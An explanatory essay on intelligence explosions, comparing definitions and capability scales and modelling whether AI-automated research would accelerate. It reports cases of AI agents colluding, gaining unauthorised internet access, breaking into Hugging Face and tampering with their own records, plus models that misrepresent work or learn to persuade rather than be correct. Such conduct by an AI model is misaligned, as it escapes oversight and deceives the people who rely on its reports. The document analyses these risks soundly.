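# Intelligence explosions by level, and when superintelligence becomes dangerous

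## What an intelligence explosion is and why it might be dangerous

An intelligence explosion is a sharp acceleration of progress in artificial intelligence (AI) that happens because AI systems do the research behind their own successors. Better systems do better research, which produces still better systems, so advances that would have taken years arrive within months or less. The statistician I. J. Good described the idea in 1959. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) cite figures from Anthropic, one of the companies that build the most capable systems. In March 2026, AI did 1% of Anthropic's research and development work with no more than broad direction from people, and by August it did 26%. Chan and colleagues judge that the productivity gains from AI are still too small to set off an explosion, but that newer systems are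 probably getting close.

An explosion could bring cures forward by years or decades. It could also produce machines that people can't understand or stop, or give one company or state a lead that nobody else could counter. Experts disagree about how likely any of this is. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers et al., 2026) reports on a July 2025 workshop of people from AI companies, academia and government. The participants disagreed about whether AI research done by AI would speed up or level off, but broadly agreed that an explosion was possible and worth preparing for now.

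### Good's argument

The classic statement of the idea is Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). It defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Since designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines than people can. Good concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, which would leave human intelligence far behind.

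As it stands, this yields only one better machine. The philosopher David Chalmers explains in *The Singularity* (2010) why there should be a series of them. If people build a machine, M1, that is better than they are at designing machines, then M1 can design something more intelligent than the best machine people can design. People designed M1, so M1 can design a machine more intelligent than itself, M2. M2 is a better designer than M1, so the same reasoning yields M3, and the series continues for as long as each machine does what it is capable of doing.

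That last condition can fail. Chalmers calls the things that could prevent intelligent systems from using their capacity to create other intelligent systems "defeaters". Examples are a nuclear war, a decision by people or the machines to stop, and an enforced ban. He also grants that the argument assumes intelligence is a single thing that can be compared between systems, and some critics deny that any such thing exists. The argument doesn't establish how much better M2 would be than M1 or how long it would take to arrive, although Good wrote that an explosion would "unquestionably" follow.

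Good's most famous line is that the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention people need ever make. Chalmers's quotation stops there, but Good's full sentence, quoted in flyingpenguin's *Good 1964*, adds the condition that the machine must be "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

Those words matter because people would already need some control over the machine to get it to tell them how to control it. They would also have trouble checking its advice, since by definition it understands machine design better than they do. Good did not see this as a reason to stop. His paper opens with the claim that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early. But in an earlier report, *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, Good (1959) wrote that the explosion might lead to a utopia or to the extermination of the human race, and that the important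 thing would be to give the machines "the aim of serving human beings".

### Competing definitions

Good never said how fast progress must be to count as an explosion, and later authors have defined the term in incompatible ways. Chan and colleagues mean a dramatic AI-driven acceleration that compresses years of advances into months or less. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, mean that AI capabilities go to infinity in finite time. If a company made five years' worth of progress in six months and then stalled for good, that would be an intelligence explosion under the first definition but not the second. It might still include a period of what Cunningham and colleagues call self-sustaining acceleration, in which AI systems speed up progress without any growth in outside inputs such as human labour or computing power.

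It may seem odd that anything could reach infinity in finite time. Chalmers quotes an example from a 1996 article by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. Computing speed doubles with every two years of research, and the researchers are themselves programs running on computers. The first doubling takes two years. The researchers now run twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, then three. The total is

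2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4 years,

and by the end of the fourth year the number of doublings, and with it the speed, has passed every finite limit. Mathematicians call such a point a singularity. Futurists borrowed the word for something looser, the point at which machine-driven change escapes human prediction, and this needs no infinite quantity at all. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, doubts that anyone in the field expects a real quantity to become infinite. A curve of this kind is a model, useful over some stretch of time, that stops fitting before the singularity arrives.

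Yudkowsky's example also involves speed alone. Chalmers points out that a speed explosion and an intelligence explosion are logically independent, because a mind that runs a thousand times faster need not have better ideas. Both also differ from a general boom in technology or the economy. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky complained that researchers had written several formulas for sharp speedups in economic or technological growth but hardly any for Good's thesis itself. *Against the singularity hypothesis* breaks such claims into three parts: a quantity, a prediction that its growth will accelerate, and a prediction that the acceleration will bring a break in human history. Two authors can agree that growth will accelerate but have different quantities in mind.

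From here on, "intelligence explosion" means AI speeding up AI progress so much that years of progress happen in months or less, whatever happens afterwards. "Superintelligence" means an AI system much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks. An intelligence explosion could end well short of superintelligence, and AI could also become superintelligent slowly, without an explosion.

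### Three claims that people run together

Most worries about an intelligence explosion combine the beliefs that machines will surpass people, that progress will then accelerate, and that the result will be dangerous. Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012), in *Intelligence explosion*, argued for similar claims separately. They saw a substantial chance of human-level AI before 2100, and a good chance that an explosion would then lead to vastly superhuman AI. They also held that an uncontrolled explosion could destroy everything people value, while a controlled one would benefit humanity enormously. These claims are worth keeping apart because each can be true without the others.

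Machines could surpass people without their progress accelerating. A machine might outthink every human researcher in a field where good ideas run out faster than its skill grows. Its successor might be 10% better, the next 5%, the next 2.5%, with the gains continuing to halve. Each machine would improve on the last, as Good said, but none would ever be even 25% better than the first. The machines may also never hurt anyone if their owners use them only to check proofs.

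AI progress could accelerate without any single machine surpassing people. Suppose AI systems are only about as good as a competent human researcher, and each round of their research halves the cost of running them. The same computers can then run twice as many systems, and the larger workforce finds the next saving sooner. Ord calls this a "labour explosion". A million such systems would together outdo any human team, but this need not lead to disaster if they do what their developers intend and the developers keep watch over them.

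AI has already been dangerous on a small scale without an intelligence explosion or machines that surpass people across the board. Chan and colleagues describe a security breach, though not a catastrophe, that happened after OpenAI set roughly 1,200 of its AI agents (systems that use software tools to carry out tasks over many steps) to work on hacking tests in isolation from one another. The agents coordinated through a makeshift message board, obtained unauthorised internet access, broke into the AI company Hugging Face to get private information, and tried to tamper with the records of what they had done.

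The usual mistake is to establish one of these claims and then draw a conclusion about another. For example, a critic might show that research has diminishing returns and conclude that AI is safe, or an enthusiast might see a system beat the best mathematicians and conclude that it will soon escape human control. The mistake is easy to spot because neither of them has considered what the system would try to do or what it could get access to.

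### How developers train AI systems

It is hard to know what a machine would try to do because of the way developers make it. They start a modern AI system with a neural network, which is made of layers of simple processing units joined by connections of adjustable strength. A training procedure then sets these strengths, or "weights", so nobody writes out the system's behaviour rule by rule.

Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, describe the process in stages. In pre-training, the network works through billions or trillions of examples of text, images or sound, and an algorithm adjusts the weights whenever the network makes a mistake. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. The resulting model has broad knowledge but is not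 yet much use as an assistant. In post-training, developers show it examples of the answers they want, or use reinforcement learning, which rewards outputs that score well and penalises those that score badly. People can do the scoring, but in mathematics and programming an automatic check can often replace them. Developers then turn the model into an agent by adding software that lets it keep notes, browse the web and run programs.

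More computing power, or "compute", allows larger training runs. It also lets a finished system work through more intermediate steps before it answers, which improves its answers to hard problems. Researchers need compute to run experiments on new ideas. Most importantly for an explosion, a company can use its chips to run many copies of a finished system at once. The leading companies now employ thousands of researchers. Chan and colleagues estimate that if AI systems reached expert level in AI research, at running costs like today's, a single leading developer's compute could sustain the equivalent of at least millions of top human researchers.

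Better software can also be used almost immediately to make the next improvement, while better chips first require years of manufacturing and construction. This is why most of the current debate is about software.

### Why skill and aims are different things

Training rewards a system's output, because that is what developers can measure, so a system can score well for reasons nobody intended. Bengio and colleagues give the example of an agent trained to collect a coin in a video game. The coin was always in the same place during training, and when researchers moved it, the agent ran past it to the old location. The agent was still as good at getting through the level, but it used that skill to pursue the wrong goal.

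In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) call a system aligned to a party if it pursues the objectives that party intends, and misaligned if it pursues unintended ones. A system's "aims" here are whatever it reliably steers towards, and the term doesn't assume that the system has feelings or consciousness.

A model's aims can also change while its skill stays much the same. In 2025, Betley and colleagues took a well-behaved language model and trained it further on 6,000 examples of insecure code. According to *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), the model then began to praise dictators and recommend crimes when asked about subjects unrelated to code. Most of the effect disappeared when the researchers presented the same code as material for a security course, so what the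 model learned about programming cannot account for the difference.

Greater intelligence would not necessarily correct a system's bad aims. A more capable system may well understand better what its developers wanted and still not pursue it, and greater skill would make it more effective at pursuing a wrong aim. Bengio and colleagues describe an experiment that is relevant to Good's proviso. Feedback from human judges made AI systems better at convincing the judges that their answers were correct, but no better at giving correct answers. If someone asked a machine trained this way how to keep it under control, it might give a persuasive answer that was wrong.

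Uuk and colleagues note that developers might still control a misaligned system with sufficient safety measures, and how much harm it could do depends on what it can access.

An explosion would make all of this harder to manage. People would have only months to find and fix faults that might otherwise have taken ten years, while AI systems took over the research in which people used to notice them. Ord adds that a single misaligned system in charge of designing its successors could deliberately corrupt every one of them. Even obedient machines could do damage by widening gaps in power, since a rival a few months behind would be years behind in capability. Chan and colleagues allow, however, that AI could also speed up safety research, and that machines may become superhuman in narrow fields such as mathematics long before they do so in general, which would give society time to respond. But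 some protections cannot keep pace. Even if AI sped up the design of viruses and vaccines equally, a virus spreads by itself, while people have to make and administer every dose of vaccine.

### Who has to judge, and in what order

Developers face these judgements first, because they use new models inside the company before releasing them. Outside evaluators test the systems and weigh the developers' evidence, but Toner and colleagues found that almost everything they know about the automation of AI research comes from patchy, voluntary releases by the companies. Governments decide what to require of both developers and evaluators. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI already lists loss of control as one of four risks that developers must assess, and Chan and colleagues want governments to consider standard reports on how much AI research is automated.

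Anyone deciding how to handle a possible intelligence explosion has to work through the same steps. They first state which level of capability they are talking about, and test whether AI research done by AI would keep accelerating by itself. If it would, they estimate how fast the explosion would go and where it would stop. They then check whether the conditions that make a capable machine dangerous are present, find the lowest level of capability at which those conditions could lead to catastrophe, and work out what changes at full superintelligence. They need these answers before they can choose which kinds of machine to build, decide whether and when to build superintelligence, and set thresholds, the levels of capability at which a developer must add safeguards or stop.

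## Stating which level of machine capability is meant

"Superintelligence" can mean a system slightly better than the best person at most tasks, or one as far beyond Einstein as Einstein was beyond a mouse. An argument about danger can hold for the second kind of system but not the first. Researchers have devised several scales for specifying which level of capability they mean, each suited to a different kind of claim.

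### Chalmers's three levels

Chalmers defines his levels by comparison with people. "AI" is at least as intelligent as an average human, though people ordinarily use the term for far less intelligent systems too. "AI+" is more intelligent than the most intelligent human. "AI++", his term for superintelligence, is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. The scale suits broad arguments about where AI is heading, and Chalmers uses it to argue that each level would lead to the next.

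He gives two reasons to expect the first level. The brain is a machine, so people should eventually be able to simulate it closely enough to reproduce its behaviour. Evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so people, who can plan ahead, should be able to do the same much faster. Writing in 2010, he thought human-level AI more likely than not before 2100, but said he would be surprised to see it within three decades.

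The step to AI+ depends on how people get to AI. Chalmers calls a method "extendible" if people can easily improve it to produce more intelligent systems. Machine learning probably qualifies, because developers can improve the learning algorithm or train for longer. Simulating a brain doesn't, because a more accurate simulation is still only as intelligent as the brain. AI+ would also be out of reach if humans were already as intelligent as anything can be, or as intelligent as anything humans can build. Chalmers finds this implausible, and machines that already beat every human in particular fields make it harder to believe.

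The step to AI++ is Good's argument with an unstated premise made explicit. This premise, which Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, is that more intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. The thesis fails if the gains shrink from one machine to the next, or if more intelligent systems aren't better designers. Chalmers allows decades for the step to AI++, so his argument could succeed without an intelligence explosion in the sense of years of progress within months.

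He also answers critics who deny that intelligence is a single thing. The argument needs only one ability that can be used to improve itself. Programming might qualify, if better AI programmers could build better AI programmers. Other abilities would then explode only if they rose along with it, as scientific skill might but wisdom might not. Anyone who predicts an explosion should therefore say which ability they expect to explode.

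### Faster, more numerous or smarter

Chalmers's levels describe how far a system outperforms people but not how. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguished speed, collective and quality superintelligence. A speed superintelligence can do everything a human mind can do, but much faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds that together far outperform any existing mind or organisation across many general fields. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and vastly smarter.

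The distinction helps predict what a system will be good at. A thousand copies of a good engineer can design an aircraft sooner than one can, because the work splits into parts, but they may not help with a problem that needs an idea none of them could have. Running one copy a thousand times faster won't make a drug trial finish sooner, because the patients still respond at their own pace. But Bostrom also argued that any one kind of superintelligence could eventually build the others, so a company that only wants a larger or faster workforce may end up with a smarter one.

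### Performance and generality

AI systems are often excellent at one thing and poor at another. *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023), a paper from the AI developer Google DeepMind, therefore rates performance and generality separately. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a loose term for AI at least as capable as a human at most tasks.

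On the scale proposed by Morris and colleagues, an Emerging system equals or slightly beats an unskilled person. A Competent system does at least as well as the median skilled adult. An Expert system reaches the 90th percentile of skilled adults, a Virtuoso system reaches the 99th, and a Superhuman system outperforms everyone. (They renamed the Virtuoso level "Exceptional" in 2025.) Each rating can apply to a narrow system or a general one. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, is Superhuman Narrow AI. A general rating depends on performance across most cognitive tasks, so ChatGPT in 2023 was only Emerging AGI, even though it was Competent at short essays and simple programs.

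A general rating can therefore hide a system's best skills, which may be the ones that make it dangerous. Morris and colleagues warn that the order in which skills arrive matters for safety, and give the example of a system that becomes strong at chemical engineering before ethical reasoning. They also don't specify which tasks count or how many a system must pass, beyond guessing that the share is very high but below 100%. As a result, two careful evaluators could give the same system different ratings.

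*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a later proposal from Google DeepMind, replaces the single general rating with a separate rating for each of ten mental faculties, including memory, reasoning, attention, learning and social cognition. Each rating would be the percentage of people whom the system outperforms on tests it has never seen. This makes weaknesses visible, but Burnell and colleagues acknowledge that good tests are still largely missing for several faculties, including learning and attention.

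The same percentile also means different things in the two papers, because they use different comparison groups. Morris and colleagues compare a system with adults who have the relevant skill, while Burnell and colleagues compare it with a representative sample of adults who finished secondary school. In most countries, someone with a year of evening classes in Finnish would beat 99% of the second group at translating Finnish but come close to last among people who translate it for a living.

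### Milestones in automated research

The most important skills for an intelligence explosion are the ones that AI researchers use. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) bases its forecast on milestones for these skills. It separates coding from "research taste", which is skill at choosing directions, selecting experiments and learning from the results.

| Milestone | Definition | How the forecasters make it precise |
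|---|---|---|
| Automated Coder | Can do all the coding at a leading AI company, replacing its whole coding staff | Working alone, matches the output of the human coders working without AI, on 5% of the company's compute |
| Superhuman AI Researcher | Can do all AI research and development, making human researchers obsolete | Has research taste equal to a full research staff who are all as good as the company's best researcher, on 1% of its compute; is also an Automated Coder |
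| Superintelligent AI Researcher | Leads the company's best researcher by twice as much as that person leads the median researcher | Works within the same compute limits |
| Top-human-Expert-Dominating AI | Matches or beats leading human experts in almost every kind of mental work | With a large technology company's resources and three months to prepare, could automate 95% of US remote jobs, though not all at once |
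| Artificial Superintelligence | Leads the best humans by twice as much as they lead the median professional, at virtually all cognitive tasks | Could do those same remote jobs to that standard |

The AI Futures Project measures "twice as much" in standard deviations, the usual measure of how widely a group's scores spread. If a company's best researcher is one in a thousand, that researcher is about 3.1 standard deviations above the median on a normal bell curve, and a Superintelligent AI Researcher would have to be 3.1 + 2 × 3.1 = 9.3 above it. About one person in a hundred billion billion would reach that level. The forecasters suggest imagining researchers drawn from parallel Earths, which makes the definition exact but impossible to test directly.

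The names can also mislead. A Superhuman AI Researcher only has to match the best human's research taste. The research milestones also do not guarantee any skill outside AI research, and the AI Futures Project calls its own conversion from research ability to general ability very rough.

The word "superintelligence" can cover a wide range of capability under these definitions. A system slightly better than every human at virtually all cognitive tasks would be an artificial superintelligence to Morris and colleagues, AI+ to Chalmers, and a Top-human-Expert-Dominating AI to the AI Futures Project. The AI Futures Project, whose definition is used here, would call it superintelligent only if it had a clear lead, and Chalmers only if the lead were enormous. People often make the mistake of showing that a system will meet the weakest definition and then describing the consequences of meeting the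 strongest. Readers can catch this mistake by replacing the word with its definition and checking whether the argument still works.

### Why one number is not enough

Two systems can get the same overall capability score and still need very different precautions. *An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI* (Chojecki, 2025) combines ten measures, including planning, generality and autonomy, into one score by taking their weighted geometric mean. With only two measures and equal weights, this means multiplying the scores and taking the square root. A system that scores 0.9 for planning and 0.1 for autonomy gets √(0.9 × 0.1) = 0.3, and so does one that scores 0.1 for planning and 0.9 for autonomy. The first system plans very well but stops for instructions after almost every action, while the second plans badly but runs for days unattended. Such differences are presumably one reason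 Chojecki also sets minimum scores on separate measures.

Autonomy should have its own entry because developers can choose it. Morris and colleagues describe roles for AI ranging from a tool under a person's full control, through consultant and collaborator, to a fully autonomous agent. They think that greater capability "unlocks" the more autonomous roles but doesn't oblige anyone to use them. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) goes further and treats autonomy as a design decision separate from capability. Its levels depend on whether the user operates the agent, collaborates with it, advises it, approves its actions or merely observes it. The same model with the same tools can work at any of these levels.

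Feng and colleagues also separate autonomy from the range of things an agent can do. An agent with only a calculator can do very little, but it is highly autonomous if it runs in the background with nobody watching. Another agent might have a web browser, a code editor and access to someone's files, yet have little autonomy because it asks before every step.

The number of copies also varies independently. It depends on how many chips the owner has and how much computing each copy needs, so it can rise sharply, as in a labour explosion, without any copy becoming more capable. None of the scales above includes the number of copies, although the compute limits in the AI Futures Project's definitions come close. A useful description of a machine has to give its capability, generality, autonomy and number of copies separately.

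### Where the systems of late 2026 stand

AI systems have now solved famous open problems in mathematics. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's launch announcement for its model of that name, reports that the model has helped to solve problems that had long been open. OpenAI also reports that it scored 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a collection of very difficult mathematics problems, and 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a test of reasoning about unfamiliar puzzles. Its score was less impressive on OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating a computer, at 72.6%.

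Ordinary office work has turned out to be harder for AI models than some of this mathematics. The research group Epoch AI gave models its own staff's work, including graphic design and planning research projects. *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) describes the October round, which had six models and 11 tasks, and gives the verdict as "not yet". *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the leaders, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, earned an average of 65% of the available marks. Epoch tested newer versions in November. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of six models met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task. In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempts and had trouble identifying the important findings. They also preferred their own output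 to better work by people.

The two results are compatible. Mathematics is easier to train for because work can be checked automatically, while no automatic check exists for whether a research project is worth doing. Hong and colleagues add that benchmarks tend to include tasks that are easy to grade, and that developers sometimes train for the test. Their own evidence is limited to a handful of tasks at one organisation, whose staff may set a higher standard than the median professional would meet. A model can also fail every task despite earning most of the marks on each.

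Even a broad average of benchmarks misses much of this. In October, GPT-6 Astra scored higher than Fable 5.1 on Epoch's capabilities index, but the two tied when doing Epoch's work. In November, their successors scored about the same on the index, but Hong found that Fable 5.2 led by 17 points on the work.

A model's level of skill in software engineering is just as hard to determine. The newsletter Latent Space tried GPT-6 Astra on practical tasks when the model launched in September and judged it a fully capable AI engineer. Two months later, *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) ranked Astra's successor first overall on a test covering 11 fields, from chip design to law, but found it bad at software engineering.

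People therefore put different labels on the same system. Latent Space also reported that OpenAI's Greg Brockman said AGI had arrived with GPT-6 Astra, while his colleague Jakub Pachocki called it an automated research intern. Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, defines AGI as AI that matches most human experts at most intellectual tasks people can do with a computer, and concludes that Fable 5.2 is "almost" there. Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, tested the claim that AI is already AGI because it outperforms a well-educated adult at many cognitive tasks. On evidence from 2024 and 2025, the claim held only under definitions based on task performance, and failed under others, such as those based on how efficiently a system learns new skills.

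On the scales described above, the best systems of late 2026 are probably Competent AGI, with Superhuman skill in parts of mathematics. They aren't AI+ in any general sense, because good human researchers still outdo them. They also fall short of a Superhuman AI Researcher, which would do all of a company's research, whereas AI led 26% of Anthropic's in August. The Automated Coder milestone is harder to judge, because the decisive test would be to remove all of a company's human coders and see whether its work slowed down.

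### When growth depends on the measure

Saying how fast a system is improving is harder still. Ord illustrates the problem with chess programs, which researchers rate in Elo points. A lead of 400 points means odds of about ten to one in the stronger player's favour. If a program gains 400 points every decade, its rating rises in a straight line, so its progress looks steady. But its odds against an opponent who never improves grow about tenfold each decade, so the same progress also looks exponential.

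Progress can look steady in Elo and accelerating in odds because Elo is essentially the logarithm of the odds. If a quantity A grows exponentially, so that dA/dt = kA, then its logarithm B grows at the constant rate dB/dt = k. Whether AI progress is "accelerating" can thus depend on which measure someone plots. Chalmers grants that his own argument for AI++ can succeed on one measure of intelligence and fail on the logarithm of that measure.

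Whether a curve rises to infinity can also depend on the measure. A curve that does so will still do so after taking logarithms, because the logarithm of a quantity that grows without bound also grows without bound, but it will level off on a measure with a ceiling. Suppose a machine fails once every 10 hours, then once every 100, then once every 1,000. Its chance of getting through a given hour without failing rises from about 90% to 99% to 99.9%. If its developers remove the last fault, the time between failures becomes infinite, but the success rate only reaches 100%.

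Ord applies this to one of the most widely used measures of AI progress. The evaluation group METR estimates an AI system's "time horizon", the length of the tasks it can complete with a given reliability, measured by how long they take a person. The AI Futures Project expects horizons to become infinite eventually. It reasons that a horizon marks the task length beyond which it is better to hire a person, and that no such length exists once AI beats people at tasks of every length. Ord accepts that this could happen but denies that it would prove general intelligence. The system would be perfectly reliable at the kinds of computer task in the test but might still be unable to learn continually, learn from a few examples or come up with original ideas. METR's tasks run only to 16 hours, and METR says the current version of the test can't measure longer horizons.

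Redrawing a dramatic capability curve on another reasonable scale helps test it. If the curve no longer looks dramatic, the effect came from the choice of scale. A claim that a system can now do a particular job it couldn't do last year doesn't depend on that choice.

### A hypothetical machine

For example, suppose a company has an AI system that equals the best human AI researchers at choosing experiments, writing the code and interpreting the results. The company runs a million copies on its own chips. It has no robots, so the copies can affect the physical world only through people or equipment they can reach over a network. Outside AI research, each copy is about as good as a typical professional at most computer work. The company decides how much the copies may do without approval.

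The system meets the AI Futures Project's definition of a Superhuman AI Researcher if it stays within the compute limits. In Morris and colleagues' terms, it is Virtuoso at AI research and Competent in general. It isn't AI+, because no copy is more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and it isn't a superintelligence in the sense used here. The million copies together might be a collective superintelligence in Bostrom's terms, but only if they far outperformed existing organisations in many fields, not just AI research.

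## Testing whether AI research done by AI would accelerate by itself

A company with a million AI researchers would almost certainly improve its software faster than any company does today. Whether the improvement would then keep speeding up, with no new chips or staff, depends on how much each gain in AI adds to the research and how quickly the research gets harder.

### How much of the work AI already does

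AI systems wrote a few per cent of the code that Anthropic approved in January 2025 and over 80% in May 2026, according to figures that Chan and colleagues cite. AI did 26% of research and development work in August with only broad direction, but this figure is less reliable because Anthropic had its own models rate the work.

Anthropic's staff also merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, calculated that if the new code is as good and as concise as the old, coding agents alone had more than doubled a researcher's total effective output under every standard economic model Kwa tried. Others at METR disagree, and equal quality is a big assumption.

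OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) instead reports how long AI agents run. Until June 2026, the agents in OpenAI's research organisation ran for fewer hours than its people worked. By mid-August they ran for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labour, and the median researcher was using more than $600 of AI a day at list prices. These numbers measure use, not results, because an agent that runs for eight hours without making progress still counts as a full workday. Researchers were also running more experiments per person than at any time since tracking began in January 2025, but OpenAI also had far more computing power by then.

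OpenAI came closer to measuring results by having an AI classifier judge whether agents succeeded at the tasks researchers gave them. Success rates generally rose between January and July. But in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, someone had to step in at least once. Very little of what the agents wrote was high-level planning, and people still set the priorities and judge which results to pursue.

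AI systems still have weaknesses besides planning. Chan and colleagues note that GPT-6 fails some debugging tasks that experienced researchers can finish in hours or days, and that AI systems sometimes cheat or misrepresent their work. But they have also shown some research judgement. Cunningham and colleagues cite an Anthropic comparison of research decisions in which Claude Mythos Preview beat human researchers 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for Claude models from 2025.

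### The condition for acceleration

None of these figures shows whether the process feeds itself. For that, Chan and colleagues use an equation from the economics of innovation:

dA/dt = A^(1−β) · E^λ

A is the quality of AI software, and dA/dt is the speed at which it improves. E is effective research labour, meaning the number of researchers adjusted for their skill and speed. The exponent λ (lambda) measures how much extra labour helps. Doubling the workforce doubles the rate of improvement if λ is 1, but raises it by only about 41% if λ is 0.5, perhaps because researchers duplicate each other's work. The exponent β (beta) measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 0, the next 10% improvement is always as easy as the last. If β is 1, each doubling of software quality halves the rate at which the same workforce makes percentage gains.

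While people do the research, E grows only as fast as companies can hire. After full automation the researchers are themselves software, so E depends on A. In a labour explosion, for example, E doubles whenever running costs halve. Chan and colleagues therefore assume that E = kA, where k is a constant. Putting this into the equation and dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate of software quality:

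(1/A) · dA/dt = k^λ · A^(λ−β)

The growth rate rises as A rises only if λ is greater than β. Chan and colleagues call the ratio λ/β the returns to research effort, or r, so the condition for acceleration is r > 1. Each time software doubles in quality, the doubled workforce multiplies the growth rate by 2^λ, and the increased difficulty of finding new ideas divides it by 2^β. If r = 1, these effects cancel and growth is exponential. If r is below 1, progress continues, but each doubling takes longer than the one before.

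The assumption that labour grows in proportion to software quality is safest when "quality" means running cost. It is much less certain when quality means capability, because nobody knows how many ordinary researchers a better researcher is worth. If effective labour grew only with the square root of software quality (A), r would have to exceed 2 for AI research to accelerate by itself.

### Estimates of r

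Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill estimated r in 2025 from the history of three subfields of AI research. They compared progress in each with the growth of its workforce, which they approximated by counting the people who had published papers in it. Their central estimates, as Chan and colleagues report them, range from 1.2 to 1.9. The 90% intervals are 0.73 to 2.09, 0.38 to 2.71 and 1.07 to 3.21, so in two of the three subfields the data are compatible with an r below 1.

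Averaging the central estimates gives λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01. Each doubling of software quality would then multiply the growth rate by 2^0.39, or about 1.31, so each doubling would take 76% as long as the one before.

A λ of 1.40 is strange, though, because it means that twice as many researchers get 2.6 times as much done, when one would expect some of them to get in each other's way. The estimate may be this high because computing power was growing at the same time. Chan and colleagues warn that the estimates may credit researchers with gains that came from extra compute, or that only worked because of it. For example, the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, brings much larger gains when compute is plentiful than when it is scarce. With a fixed stock of chips, r would be lower than these data suggest.

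Other errors bias the estimates in the opposite direction. Most estimates leave out improvements in post-training and in the software that turns models into agents. They also leave out the possibility that one brilliant researcher can do what any number of mediocre ones can't, in which case a rise in capability would add more to effective labour than the equation assumes. Counting authors could bias the result in either direction, depending on whether the fields left out grew faster or slower than the ones included. Economists have tested equations of this kind on growth of a few per cent a year, which is far slower than growth in an intelligence explosion would be.

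Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) also concludes that r is probably above 1. It estimates that the efficiency of language models doubles roughly every six months and that software has improved faster than research effort has grown. Its evidence comes from the same years of rapid growth in compute, so its support is only partly independent.

### Computing power and data

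The r condition accounts for ideas getting harder to find, but not for a shortage of compute for experiments or of any other input besides labour. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that 90% of the compute OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went to experiments and other work outside the final training runs.

How much this matters depends on whether labour can stand in for compute. Suppose that it can do so only poorly, and that

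research effort = 2 ÷ (1/labour + 1/compute),

with both inputs starting at 1. Research effort also starts at 1. If labour rises to 10 and compute stays put, effort rises to about 1.8. If labour rises to a million, effort only reaches 2. Economists call such inputs complements. If labour and compute were good substitutes, the million researchers could find ways to manage with few experiments, and effort would keep rising.

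In *Will compute bottlenecks prevent an intelligence explosion?* (2025), Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to find out whether labour and compute are substitutes or complements in AI research, using data on four leading AI companies from 2014 to 2024. When they counted compute as a simple quantity, the two came out as substitutes. When they assumed that a useful experiment needs more compute each year as the leading models grow, the two came out as complements. Chan and colleagues take the second result to mean that an explosion driven by software alone would be impossible if experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs. More efficient algorithms wouldn't help by themselves, because they reduce the compute needed for experiments and for training runs by the same proportion.

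Nobody has shown that experiments must grow like this. Researchers already use very small tests to predict how some methods will perform at large scale, and AI researchers might get better at it. But small tests can miss what happens at the frontier. A trial that gave some teams extra researchers and others extra chips would provide much better evidence, and Cunningham and colleagues suggest that a company could run a cheaper version with AI labour.

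Fixed compute could also limit what better algorithms achieve. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the extreme case with

capability = min(A, T) × T,

where A is now algorithmic efficiency, T is training compute, and "min" picks the smaller of the two. With T at 100, raising A from 50 to 100 doubles capability from 5,000 to 10,000. Raising A further, even to a million, adds nothing until the company gets more chips. There is some evidence for a milder version of this, since algorithms have improved faster for large models than for small ones. But researchers may have developed algorithms that suit large models precisely because they expected to have more compute.

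Data may run short too. Chan and colleagues expect the supply of internet text to grow too slowly after 2028 to support even today's pace. In mathematics and programming, developers get around this by having models attempt problems and learn from the attempts that succeed. Much of AI research also allows this, because an agent can change a training method and see whether the result improves, whereas a biology model may have to wait for laboratory results.

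### Tasks that resist automation

If AI made 90% of research instantaneous and people still did the other 10% at their old speed, research would go ten times as fast, but no faster until AI took over some of the rest. OpenAI expects something like this, with the tasks that are hardest to automate taking up a growing share of researchers' effort.

AI research done by AI could produce what Cunningham and colleagues call a growth spurt. AI may be best at improvements that are easy to check, such as making a program use its chips more efficiently. But a program that already uses half of what its chips can do can at most double in speed this way. Progress would surge while such gains lasted and then slow, unless AI had meanwhile learned to find better network designs or choose better research directions. AI could also become very good at optimising algorithms, and accelerate on that measure, without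 improving as fast at work that is hard to check.

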